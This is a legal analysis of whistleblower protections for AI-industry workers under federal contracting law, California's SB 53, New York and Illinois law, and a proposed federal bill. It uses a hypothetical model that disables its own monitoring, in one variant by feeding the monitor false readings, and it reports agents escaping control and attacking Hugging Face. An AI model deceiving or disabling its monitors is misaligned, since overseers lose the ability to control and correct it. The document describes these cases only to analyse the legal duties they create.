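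The danger must also be "substantial and specific". The law that protects federal employees uses the same phrase, so courts are likely to interpret it the same way here. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which concerned a police chief's warnings about understaffing, the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A worker whose memo predicts that some future model will escape control would have trouble showing that the harm is likely or near. A log showing that a model now in use has disabled its monitoring is much more specific, although the worker still has to explain how that could hurt somebody.

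### From the inspector general to court

A worker who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the inspector general, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a reprisal that the statute forbids, or has already been the subject of another case. The inspector general must report within 180 days, or up to 360 if the worker agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate and compensate the worker.

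The burden of proof favours the worker. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. It can't defend itself by saying that a government official asked it to remove her, unless the official had authority to give the order and left it no choice. This matters in defence work because the customer may be as unhappy about the report as the employer is.

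If the agency denies relief, or makes no decision within 210 days, the worker has two years to sue in federal court, where either side can ask for a jury. If the evaluator complained on 1 February 2027 and received no decision, she could sue from 30 August 2027.

A worker who reports retaliation shouldn't wait for the inspector general's report before suing. HCAMag's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* describes the case of Ikome, a former employee of the contractor CSRA. The inspector general's extended deadline passed without a report, and Ikome filed his retaliation lawsuit two years later, on the last permitted day. A judge dismissed it in 2023 because he could have raised the claim in an earlier discrimination case about the same firing. He then asked another judge to make the inspector general produce the report, and lost again. A worker with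 several claims over one firing needs a lawyer who will plan them together.

### Whether the anti-waiver rule bars arbitration

Under both statutes, no "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" can waive the "rights and remedies" that the statute gives a worker. A company therefore can't use an employment contract to make a worker give up her protection in advance. Read literally, this rule also covers a release she signs when she leaves, though a court might make an exception if the release settles a claim she had already brought.

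Whether an arbitration clause waives rights under section 4712 is disputed. James Robertson provided computer services to the Department of Veterans Affairs as an employee of Intratek, which had made him sign an arbitration agreement before he started. Intratek fired him in 2015, and he said it did so because he had reported that its chief executive was bribing department officials. He complained to the inspector general, then sued under section 4712, arguing that the right to a jury trial was one of the rights he could not waive.

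In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer, Incorporated*, the Fifth Circuit sent Robertson's claims against the company and its chief executive to arbitration. Judge Oldham (2020) wrote that the statute gives workers a right not to suffer reprisals, and that a jury trial is only one means of enforcing that right. The Supreme Court had read other anti-waiver rules in the same way. Robertson's claim against a department employee went back to the trial court because the employee was not a party to the arbitration agreement.

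An earlier Senate draft had barred waiver "including by any predispute arbitration agreement", but Congress dropped those words before passing the law. Both sides tried to use the draft. Intratek could argue that Congress had rejected a ban on arbitration, and Robertson that it had found the words unnecessary. The court sensibly refused to guess why Congress had dropped the words.

Robertson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government agreed with his reading. In their *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2022) focused on the word "remedies". Section 4712 lets a worker sue after she has "exhausted all administrative remedies". They argued that because a person exhausts a procedure, not a sum of money, "remedies" here must mean procedures, which include lawsuits. The Supreme Court cases that Oldham relied on concerned rules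 that barred waiving "rights" but did not mention "remedies".

That is the better reading of the sentence, but the worker could still lose. Congress expressly mentioned arbitration in Sarbanes-Oxley and several similar laws, and under *Epic Systems* a court will ask why it did not mention it here. The government also argued in *Epic Systems* that a general anti-waiver rule is not enough to override the Arbitration Act. It tried to distinguish that position in a footnote, which a company's lawyers would certainly quote.

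The government nevertheless advised the Supreme Court not to take Robertson's case, because it knew of no other court that had decided the question. *Pending SCOTUS Cert Petition* (LexBlog, 2022), by Robertson's lawyers, cites the government's support but no contrary ruling. The Court declined to hear the case. *Robertson* binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A judge in California can disagree with it, but a worker there has no assurance that one will.

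Prelogar and colleagues point out that even on the Fifth Circuit's reading, a company can't use the arbitration clause to make a worker give up the first stage of the process, her complaint to the inspector general. So an agency head could order a developer to reinstate the evaluator before any arbitrator hears the case. The evaluator doesn't have that option under Dodd-Frank, where retaliation claims go straight to a court or an arbitrator.

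### Confidentiality agreements under the procurement rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. Its clause 52.203-19 bars contractors from requiring employees or subcontractors to sign or comply with confidentiality agreements that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. *52.203-19 Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017) covers any written statement about not disclosing the contractor's information, except agreements that arise from civil litigation or that a federal agency asks people to sign.

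The contractor must also tell current staff that any conflicting terms in their older agreements no longer apply. Google removed its lifetime non-disparagement clause from new contracts in 2026 without changing the old ones. A contractor could not do the same if its older agreements kept staff from reporting fraud on a federal contract.

The rule applies to contracts of any size, including purchases of ordinary commercial products, according to LexBlog. It could therefore apply even to a one-dollar contract for a chatbot. Other transaction agreements may again be a gap, because they do not automatically include FAR clauses.

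If the government determines that a contractor has broken the clause, it may not use the funds in question to pay that contractor, according to FindLaw's *48.52.203-19 Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements*. To win a contract, a company must also state when it bids that it does not require such agreements. If it knowingly lies, it may be committing fraud. These are serious threats to a company with large federal contracts, but an agency that depends on a developer's model may be reluctant to cut off payment. The clause doesn't let the worker sue for damages, but she could cite it to support the public-policy defence if the company sued her.

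The clause is narrower than the two statutes. It protects reports about waste, fraud or abuse, but not danger, and only when they go to investigators or law enforcement officials at a federal department or agency. An NDA could comply with the clause and still forbid the evaluator to warn a senator about an unsafe model. Section 4712 would still protect her from reprisal for that warning. If the company sued her for breaching the NDA, she could argue that the lawsuit was itself a reprisal.

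The government is rewriting the whole FAR under an April 2025 executive order that calls for a shorter rulebook, but it has so far kept the whistleblower rules. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025) describes the September 2025 changes to Part 3 as mostly minor. The new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the ban on restrictive agreements in section 3.909 and still requires officials to put clause 52.203-19 in their contracts. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3* required its contracting officers to use that text from 1 February 2026.

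This arrangement applies until the government adopts formal rules. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that the government proposed a permanent version in June 2026, which would keep the whistleblower requirements. According to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a second set of proposals on other parts followed in September, with a final set due before the end of the year. The ban on restrictive agreements also depends on Congress, which first put it in a spending law for 2015 and has to keep renewing it.

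### The evaluator with and without a government customer

Suppose the developer supplies the model that disabled its monitoring to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses it to sort urgent messages from patients. The contract requires the monitoring to run at all times. The evaluator can report a possible violation of a rule related to the contract if she can identify the rule. She can also report a danger to health, because an unmonitored model could rank a suicidal patient's message last. She should send her account to the department's inspector general. If the company then fires her, section 4712 protects her as long as her belief was reasonable, even if the monitoring worked better than she thought.

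Now suppose the department uses an older chatbot, and the model she is worried about runs only inside the company. She still works for a federal contractor, but her concern no longer relates to the contract, so she has to rely on the provision covering substantial and specific dangers. Her report would need to describe what the model can reach and what it might do there. She has a plausible case if the model writes code for a hospital's computer systems, but if it only summarises research papers, the company will say that the danger is neither substantial nor specific.

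If the developer has no federal contract, subcontract or grant at all, neither statute applies, however dangerous the model is.

### Red-teamers and data workers hired through other firms

Developers often hire people through intermediaries to red-team their models (attack them in search of flaws) or to label and grade training data. California's SB 53 does not protect contractors, so the federal rules matter more to these workers. An employee of a subcontractor has the same rights under section 4712 as an employee of the main contractor, but it is hard to decide which firms are subcontractors.

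*FAR Overhaul* defines "subcontractor" more broadly than "subcontract". A "subcontractor" is any firm that supplies goods or services "to or for a prime contractor", which would include almost any data firm that works for OpenAI. A "subcontract" is an agreement to supply something for the performance of a government contract or another subcontract. A worker who grades answers for the Veterans Affairs system meets both definitions. A worker who grades answers for a general model that the department later buys meets the first, but would have to argue that the work also meets the second.

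Freelancers have a bigger problem because the statutes protect an "employee". Jensine Andresen, the plaintiff in *Andresen v. Intepros Federal, Inc* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had worked as an information technology analyst at a Defense Department site under a "Sub Contractor Agreement" with IntePros. She said the company ended her job in June 2014 because she had made reports to the department's inspector general and others. The court sent the case to an arbitrator, who first considered whether she was an employee or an independent contractor without statutory protection. He dismissed all her claims in 2019, and the court confirmed his decision in 2024.

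To determine whether a worker is an employee, courts usually look at how much control the company has over the work, so the label on the agreement shouldn't be decisive. A red-teamer who chooses her own hours and tests models for five companies is probably not an employee of any of them, but one who works full time under a developer's manager has a much better argument that she is the developer's employee.

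The rule on confidentiality agreements gives freelancers more protection because it covers "employees or subcontractors" and defines subcontractors to include consultants. A freelance red-teamer may therefore be free to report fraud but have no remedy if the company stops sending her work.

| How the worker is hired | Protected from reprisal? | Protected from a restrictive NDA? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a developer with an ordinary federal contract | Yes | Yes |
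| Employee of a staffing or data firm working on that contract | Yes | Yes, because the clause must also go into subcontracts |
| Employee of a data firm working only on the developer's general models | Arguable | Arguable |
| Freelancer working on the contract for the developer | Probably not | Probably, as a consultant |
| Individual with a personal services contract with an agency | Probably | Not by this clause, which leaves out such contracts |

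Agencies must make sure that contractors and subcontractors tell their employees about these rights in writing and in the workforce's main native language. That would help data workers who don't read English well. But many of them live in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and an American court might hold that section 4712 does not protect people working abroad.

### Classified work

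Neither statute lets a worker give classified information to someone who isn't allowed to have it, and the rule on confidentiality agreements leaves the government's nondisclosure forms in force. An employee who has signed those forms can be prosecuted for a careless disclosure, even if she was right about the danger. She should ask the inspector general's office how to reach a staff member with the right clearance, without describing the classified information.

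Both statutes also exclude intelligence work. If a developer supplies a model to the National Security Agency, section 4701 doesn't protect an employee who reports the agency's activities or anything she learned while working on that contract. A different law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids reprisals against contractors' employees who report through approved channels, including the intelligence agencies' inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. It doesn't give them the same right to sue in federal court.

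## California's and New York's protections for AI workers

The federal contracting statutes help the evaluator only if her employer does business with the US government. Her protection under state employment law depends mainly on where she works. In California she can use a general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry, and SB 53, which covers certain staff at companies that train the largest AI models. New York has no AI-specific whistleblower rules, but its general law protects more people and more kinds of report than California's.

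### Reports of lawbreaking in California

California Labor Code 1102.5, reprinted in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), bars employers from making, adopting or enforcing "any rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations of law to a government or law enforcement agency. It covers violations of federal and state statutes and of federal, state and local regulations. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation, so the law protects her even if she turns out to be wrong.

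She can also tell a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If a public body is conducting an investigation or hearing, she can give it information or testify.

The same section forbids retaliation, even when the employer only believes that an employee "may disclose" something. A company therefore breaks the law if it dismisses the evaluator because it suspects she is about to write to the Attorney General, even if she never does. Reports made as part of an employee's job also count, which matters for safety staff because finding problems is their job. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew about the violation.

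The section doesn't apply to company rules that protect the confidentiality of trade secrets, or to action against employees who violate that confidentiality. If the evaluator attaches her logs to a letter, the company could say that it fired her for disclosing trade secrets and not for reporting. The federal immunity for trade secrets would block a trade-secret lawsuit but not the dismissal. She is safer under this section if she describes what she saw without attaching the logs.

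The section also does not mention contracts. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a standard NDA that every new employee signs is a "policy", but that argument is harder to make about an exit agreement that one person negotiated.

### What SB 53 adds on contracts

SB 53 closes much of that gap for frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, contains two bans on restrictive contracts. Both protect a "covered employee", which the act defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

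Under the main ban, a developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into a rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that stops a covered employee from telling listed recipients about certain dangers or breaches of SB 53. Because the ban covers enforcing contracts, not only entering into them, it applies to an NDA that the employee signed in 2023. Under the additional ban, in the next paragraph of the text that Counsel Stack (2025) publishes, a developer may not "enter into a contract that prevents" the employee from making a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects.

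The additional ban doesn't mention enforcement. If the evaluator's 2023 NDA forbids her to report tax fraud, SB 53 does not clearly stop the company from relying on it, so she would need the public-policy defence. The trade-secret exception also applies to this ban, because the ban covers only disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. The main ban has no such exception, so a covered employee who sends the Attorney General a few pages of logs about a breach of SB 53 is in a better position than a colleague who sends the same pages under the general law.

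Both bans use the word "prevents", which could cause disputes. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to *impede* a report, and the agency has used it against contracts that only made reporting less attractive. A term requiring the evaluator to notify her employer before she writes to the Attorney General makes reporting more frightening, but a company could argue that it doesn't prevent her from reporting. A lifetime ban on critical statements to "any person" prevents a report under any interpretation of the word.

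Exit agreements are also a problem because SB 53 defines a covered employee in the present tense, and a former employee no longer assesses risk for the company. The company could argue that it may enforce a promise of silence that takes effect after she leaves. She could answer that she was a covered employee when she signed, and that the act requires courts to construe it liberally. Her argument should succeed, since the ban would otherwise miss contracts like OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements.

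The act doesn't expressly declare a forbidden term void, but California courts generally refuse to enforce promises that a statute prohibits.

### Who may report what

Any employee of a frontier developer can report a breach of law under section 1102.5. SB 53 makes this right more useful to AI workers because it created legal duties that did not exist before. A frontier developer must now:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model
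- report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it
- tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith

Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must send the Office regular summaries of any risk assessments for models they use internally.

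LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, treats these duties as the act's main achievement for whistleblowers. Before 2026, an employee who knew that her company had exaggerated its safety testing often had no breach of law to report. Now the exaggeration may be a breach, and product managers and legal assistants can report it, not just safety researchers. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee."

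Only a covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law. She must have reasonable cause to believe that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

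- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion. The act also does not cover a model that tells someone how to make a weapon if the same information is already public in a similar form.

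These conditions exclude some serious dangers. If a model's faulty medical advice seriously injured two people in each of thirty hospitals, sixty people would be hurt, but probably not in a single incident, and the model would not have done any of the three listed things. LawAI also points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. The institute thinks workers will hesitate to report because nobody can calculate with much confidence the harm from a new kind of AI failure. The "reasonable cause" standard makes this less of a problem, since the evaluator doesn't have to prove that 51 people would die. But no court has decided how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is "material".

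### The evaluator's logs

The evaluator tests models for dangerous behaviour, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. What she can report depends on how the model disabled its monitoring and what the company did afterwards.

Suppose the model concealed what it was doing, for instance by sending the monitoring software false readings before shutting it down. Under SB 53, this is a critical safety incident if the model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident doesn't need to have injured anyone. If she told her manager on 1 October, the company had until 16 October to report to the Office of Emergency Services. If the company doesn't report by then, she and any colleague who knows about the missed deadline can report it as a breach of law.

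Workers might not know whether the company filed a report, because it goes to the Office and not to the public. LawAI notes that a developer that wants to avoid mistaken complaints has a good reason to tell its staff when it has filed one.

Now suppose the model openly shut down the monitoring software because the software was slowing a task, and recorded this in its log. Without deception, an injury or an actual catastrophe, this is not a critical safety incident, and the 15-day deadline does not apply. The company may still have broken the law. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. If the published framework promises that staff will suspend any such model until they have investigated, and the company kept using it, the company violated its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

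If the framework is vague enough that the company complied with it, she has to rely on the catastrophic risk. The model arguably evaded its developer's control, so the dispute would be about the scale of the possible harm. She has a plausible case if the model writes security updates that go straight to dozens of banks, because one bad update could do more than $1 billion in damage, but she would struggle if it sorts job applications. A colleague who is not a covered employee could not use SB 53 for this report.

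She would be wise to write one letter that states every ground she honestly believes: what the model did, which duty she thinks the company breached, and how the failure could cause mass harm. If a judge later rejects one ground, another may still protect her.

### Recipients and the anonymous channel

SB 53 protects disclosures to four recipients: the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the covered employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The evaluator's conversation with her manager is therefore protected if she had reasonable cause for concern. She doesn't have to report internally before going to the Attorney General.

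SB 53's list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 still protects a worker who tells the Office about a breach of law, because it covers reports to any government agency, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she warns the Office about a lawful danger. SB 53 also doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The list clearly excludes journalists and evaluators such as METR.

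If the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October worked in California, SB 53 would protect any warning they gave a manager about a danger that met the act's test. It would not protect what they told METR.

A covered employee can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. LawAI's criticism that the government channels have no confidentiality requirement therefore goes too far. But the Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A worker who needs strict secrecy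 may want to ask about this before giving her name.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them.

She needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a breach to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to win a retaliation claim. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore use the channel as the act intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and fires her. The company may identify her easily if only six people had access to the logs.

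### Proof and penalties

An employee who sues under either California law has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

Critics have focused on the fine for retaliation, which section 1102.5 caps at $10,000 per employee for each violation. LawAI calls this meagre because a large frontier developer takes in more than $500 million a year. SB 53 has penalties of up to $1 million, but they apply when a large developer breaks its transparency, reporting or framework duties, not when it retaliates against an employee.

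Covered employees could be in a slightly worse position than LawAI suggests. The $10,000 penalty applies to violations of "this section", meaning section 1102.5. If a company punishes a covered employee only for reporting a danger that breaks no law, the employee would sue under SB 53's own section, which contains no fixed penalty.

Damages are a more serious threat to the company. An engineer who loses $2 million in unvested equity can sue for that amount, plus legal fees if she wins. California also lets employees sue for wrongful discharge when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy, and juries in those cases can award punitive damages. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state Supreme Court allowed such a claim by an inspector who said his employer had fired him for objecting to the shipment of defective aircraft parts. The court relied on federal aviation safety regulations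 as the source of the public policy. An AI worker could try to base a similar claim on SB 53's safety duties.

LawAI also objects that SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers' families, a concern in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 already provides some of this protection by forbidding employers to retaliate against an employee because a relative made a report under that section. If a lab retaliates against a man because his wife, who also works there, reported a breach of law, he has a claim, but he may not have one if she reported only a catastrophic risk.

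### How the bill lost its contractors

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. SB 53 passed the Senate 37–0. Earlier versions of the bill protected contractors as well as employees.

Amendments dated 5 September 2025 removed contractors from the bill's protections. The Assembly committee's analysis for a hearing six days later lists this among many changes the bill's backers accepted to address opponents' concerns. Other changes eliminated independent audits, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions since the amendments. The opponents included two industry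 groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The AI developer Anthropic supported the bill.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Three months later, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argued that the late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong for the safety staff whom the act clearly covers, but it is fair for freelance red-teamers. They may find the most dangerous behaviour in a model, yet neither California law protects them unless a court decides that they are employees.

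Workers employed by an outside firm have a somewhat better chance of protection. Section 1102.5 treats some "client employers" as employers. These are, broadly, businesses that use a labour contractor to supply workers for their usual business. A data labeller placed at an AI company by a staffing firm might therefore have a claim against the AI company as well as the staffing firm, although the definition leaves out most salaried professionals.

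SB 53 is also unclear about which employees it covers. According to LawAI, a narrow reading would include only people who deal with catastrophic risks, while a broad one would include everyone who works on information security. The text gives the broad reading good support, because its definition of a critical safety incident for whistleblower purposes includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes only a loss of property, and security staff work to prevent such access. LawAI concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. The law probably doesn't protect an engineer who notices a problem outside her own job.

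Supporters can defend the restriction by arguing that the people responsible for these risks are the best judges of them, an advantage LawAI acknowledges. But that is a better reason to take their reports seriously than to let a company fire other workers for reporting. Supporters can also argue more generally that a modest law can pass when a stronger one may not, as the veto of SB 1047 showed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

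### Which companies qualify

LawAI found in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI also had enough revenue to be a large frontier developer. That count is out of date. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies subject to a new Illinois law with the same thresholds. xAI should also count as large, because it now belongs to SpaceX and the revenue test includes affiliates.

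Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test. Their newest models very probably exceed the computing threshold too, though companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. Employees may soon be able to check more easily whether their employer qualifies, because from January 2027 large frontier developers must file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state will publish a list of those that file.

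A startup that trains only smaller models is not a frontier developer, even if one of them is dangerous. But at a company that does qualify, the whistleblower rules cover risks from all its foundation models (broad, general-purpose models), including those below the threshold. The rules also cover staff at a company that is still training its first very large model.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a secrecy term in a defence contract might override it. Congress could also override the act altogether, and some federal proposals would do so.

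### The first lawsuits

No published decision appears to have interpreted SB 53's whistleblower rules yet. In the lawsuits so far, much depends on whether the worker reported a danger or a violation of the law.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the summer's best-known incident, the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The attack seems to have fallen outside the reporting duty, perhaps partly because an amendment limited some reportable incidents to those causing actual harm. If OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, an employee who was not a covered employee could not have relied on a missed deadline.

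She might instead have reported misleading statements. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight when they did not. If such an assurance was a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, it violated SB 53, and any employee could have reported it. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, but the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

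According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If the state's allegations are accurate, an employee's account could be very useful to the state. Section 1102.5 specifically protects people who give information about a suspected breach of law to a public body conducting an investigation.

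Four nonprofit groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month over escaped AI agents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against the companies, not compensation for a dismissed worker.

Devin Kim's suit against xAI is the retaliation case to watch. SB 53 came too late to help him, so he needs to connect his safety warnings to a breach of law. His complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The acts he lists range from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI can argue that Kim only predicted a violation, while section 1102.5 protects employees who disclose one. If Kim had given his managers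 the same warnings in 2026, and the warnings had met SB 53's test for catastrophic risk, he would not have needed to name a law.

### New York's general law

New York Labor Law 740 protects workers who report a practice that they reasonably believe violates the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The state legislature broadened the law considerably in 2021, effective January 2022. The law doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. LawAI considers significant harm to even one person enough, though a court might ask whether a danger to one person is a danger to the *public*.

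New York's law covers former employees and individual independent contractors who carry out work for the employer's business. The freelance red-teamer whom California leaves unprotected could therefore use it if she works in New York, as could an engineer there who has no responsibility for safety. Several leading developers have New York offices, but a worker in San Francisco can't choose New York law just because her employer has an office in the state.

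A New York worker can report to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes Congress, state legislatures, individual legislators and their staff, courts, regulators, prosecutors and the police. This list is much longer than SB 53's, and it removes the doubt about whether a worker may brief a senator on a danger that breaks no law.

New York requires more of a worker before she reports outside the company. She must make a good-faith effort to notify her employer and give it a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows about the problem and won't act.

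If the evaluator worked in New York, her conversation with her manager would probably satisfy the duty to notify. The company would argue that it corrected the problem when it turned the monitoring back on. She could reply that the company kept using the model without finding out why it had disabled the monitoring software. Her reply would be stronger if she followed up with her manager in writing, explained what was still wrong, and gave him a deadline to answer.

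A worker has two years to sue and can ask for her job back, lost pay, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000. She can also seek punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly. As in California, an arbitration clause may send her claim to an arbitrator.

New York's Section 740 forbids retaliation but doesn't directly ban restrictive contracts. If a company sued a New York worker for breaking her NDA by writing to a regulator, she would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation or use the public-policy defence. A safety evaluator in California can cite a statute that directly bans contracts that prevent such reports.

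### The RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on the largest AI models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The act helps workers indirectly, by giving them more breaches of law to report under section 740. An employee who knows that her company missed the 72-hour deadline, for example, will be able to report this without having to persuade a judge that the incident was a substantial danger. But the act has no whistleblower section, and it doesn't ban restrictive NDAs, create an anonymous channel or give workers a new claim for retaliation.

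### Illinois from January 2027

Illinois followed California more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act forbids frontier developers to adopt policies or contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of it. It defines covered employees and catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, and requires the same kind of anonymous channel.

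| Law | Who may report | Dangers that break no law | Ban on restrictive contracts | Can the worker sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | No | Covers a "rule, regulation, or policy" | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Yes, above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes | No | Yes |
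| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Yes, above the threshold | Yes | No |

The last column shows the main weakness of the Illinois act. The act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue, and the penalties that Morrison Foerster describes are for failures such as missed reports and false statements, not for retaliation. A covered employee in Chicago could cite the act if her company tried to enforce an NDA against her report. If the company fired her, she would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

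An employee in Illinois will also have fewer breaches to report at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the whistleblower rules begin in January 2027 but that large developers have until January 2028 to adopt safety frameworks. During that year, she can't report her company for breaking an Illinois framework, because it doesn't have to have one yet. A colleague in California who knows the same facts can already report a breach of the framework that SB 53 requires.

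## What the proposed federal AI whistleblower law would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would give AI workers a federal claim if a company punished them for reporting a danger. This would help freelance red-teamers in California, who have almost no protection under state law, and safety researchers in Illinois, who will not be able to sue under that state's new AI act. The bill would also keep these claims out of forced arbitration, which no state can do. It would do less about NDAs, because companies could still use them.

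Senator Grassley, who questioned OpenAI about its NDAs in 2024, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. Five other senators joined him, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460, which forbids retaliation in the same words as the Senate bill.

### Who could use it, and what they could report

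The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an "employer" as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum for computing power, so it would apply to a startup that trains small models and to a hospital that only uses them.

A worker could report:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed during it
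- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

She would need only a reasonable belief that her information fitted one of these descriptions.

The item on federal law covers much more than AI safety. A driver could apparently use this bill if she reported unpaid overtime because a delivery company's scheduling software kept shortening drivers' recorded hours. The item on security is narrower. It would protect an engineer who reported that outsiders can reach the weights of her company's newest model, but probably not if the model were three years out of date.

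The evaluator who found that a model had disabled its monitoring would rely mainly on the bill's item about dangers. She wouldn't have to meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, but she would need to reasonably believe that the company had responded badly. The company would argue, as it would under New York's law, that turning the monitoring back on was enough.

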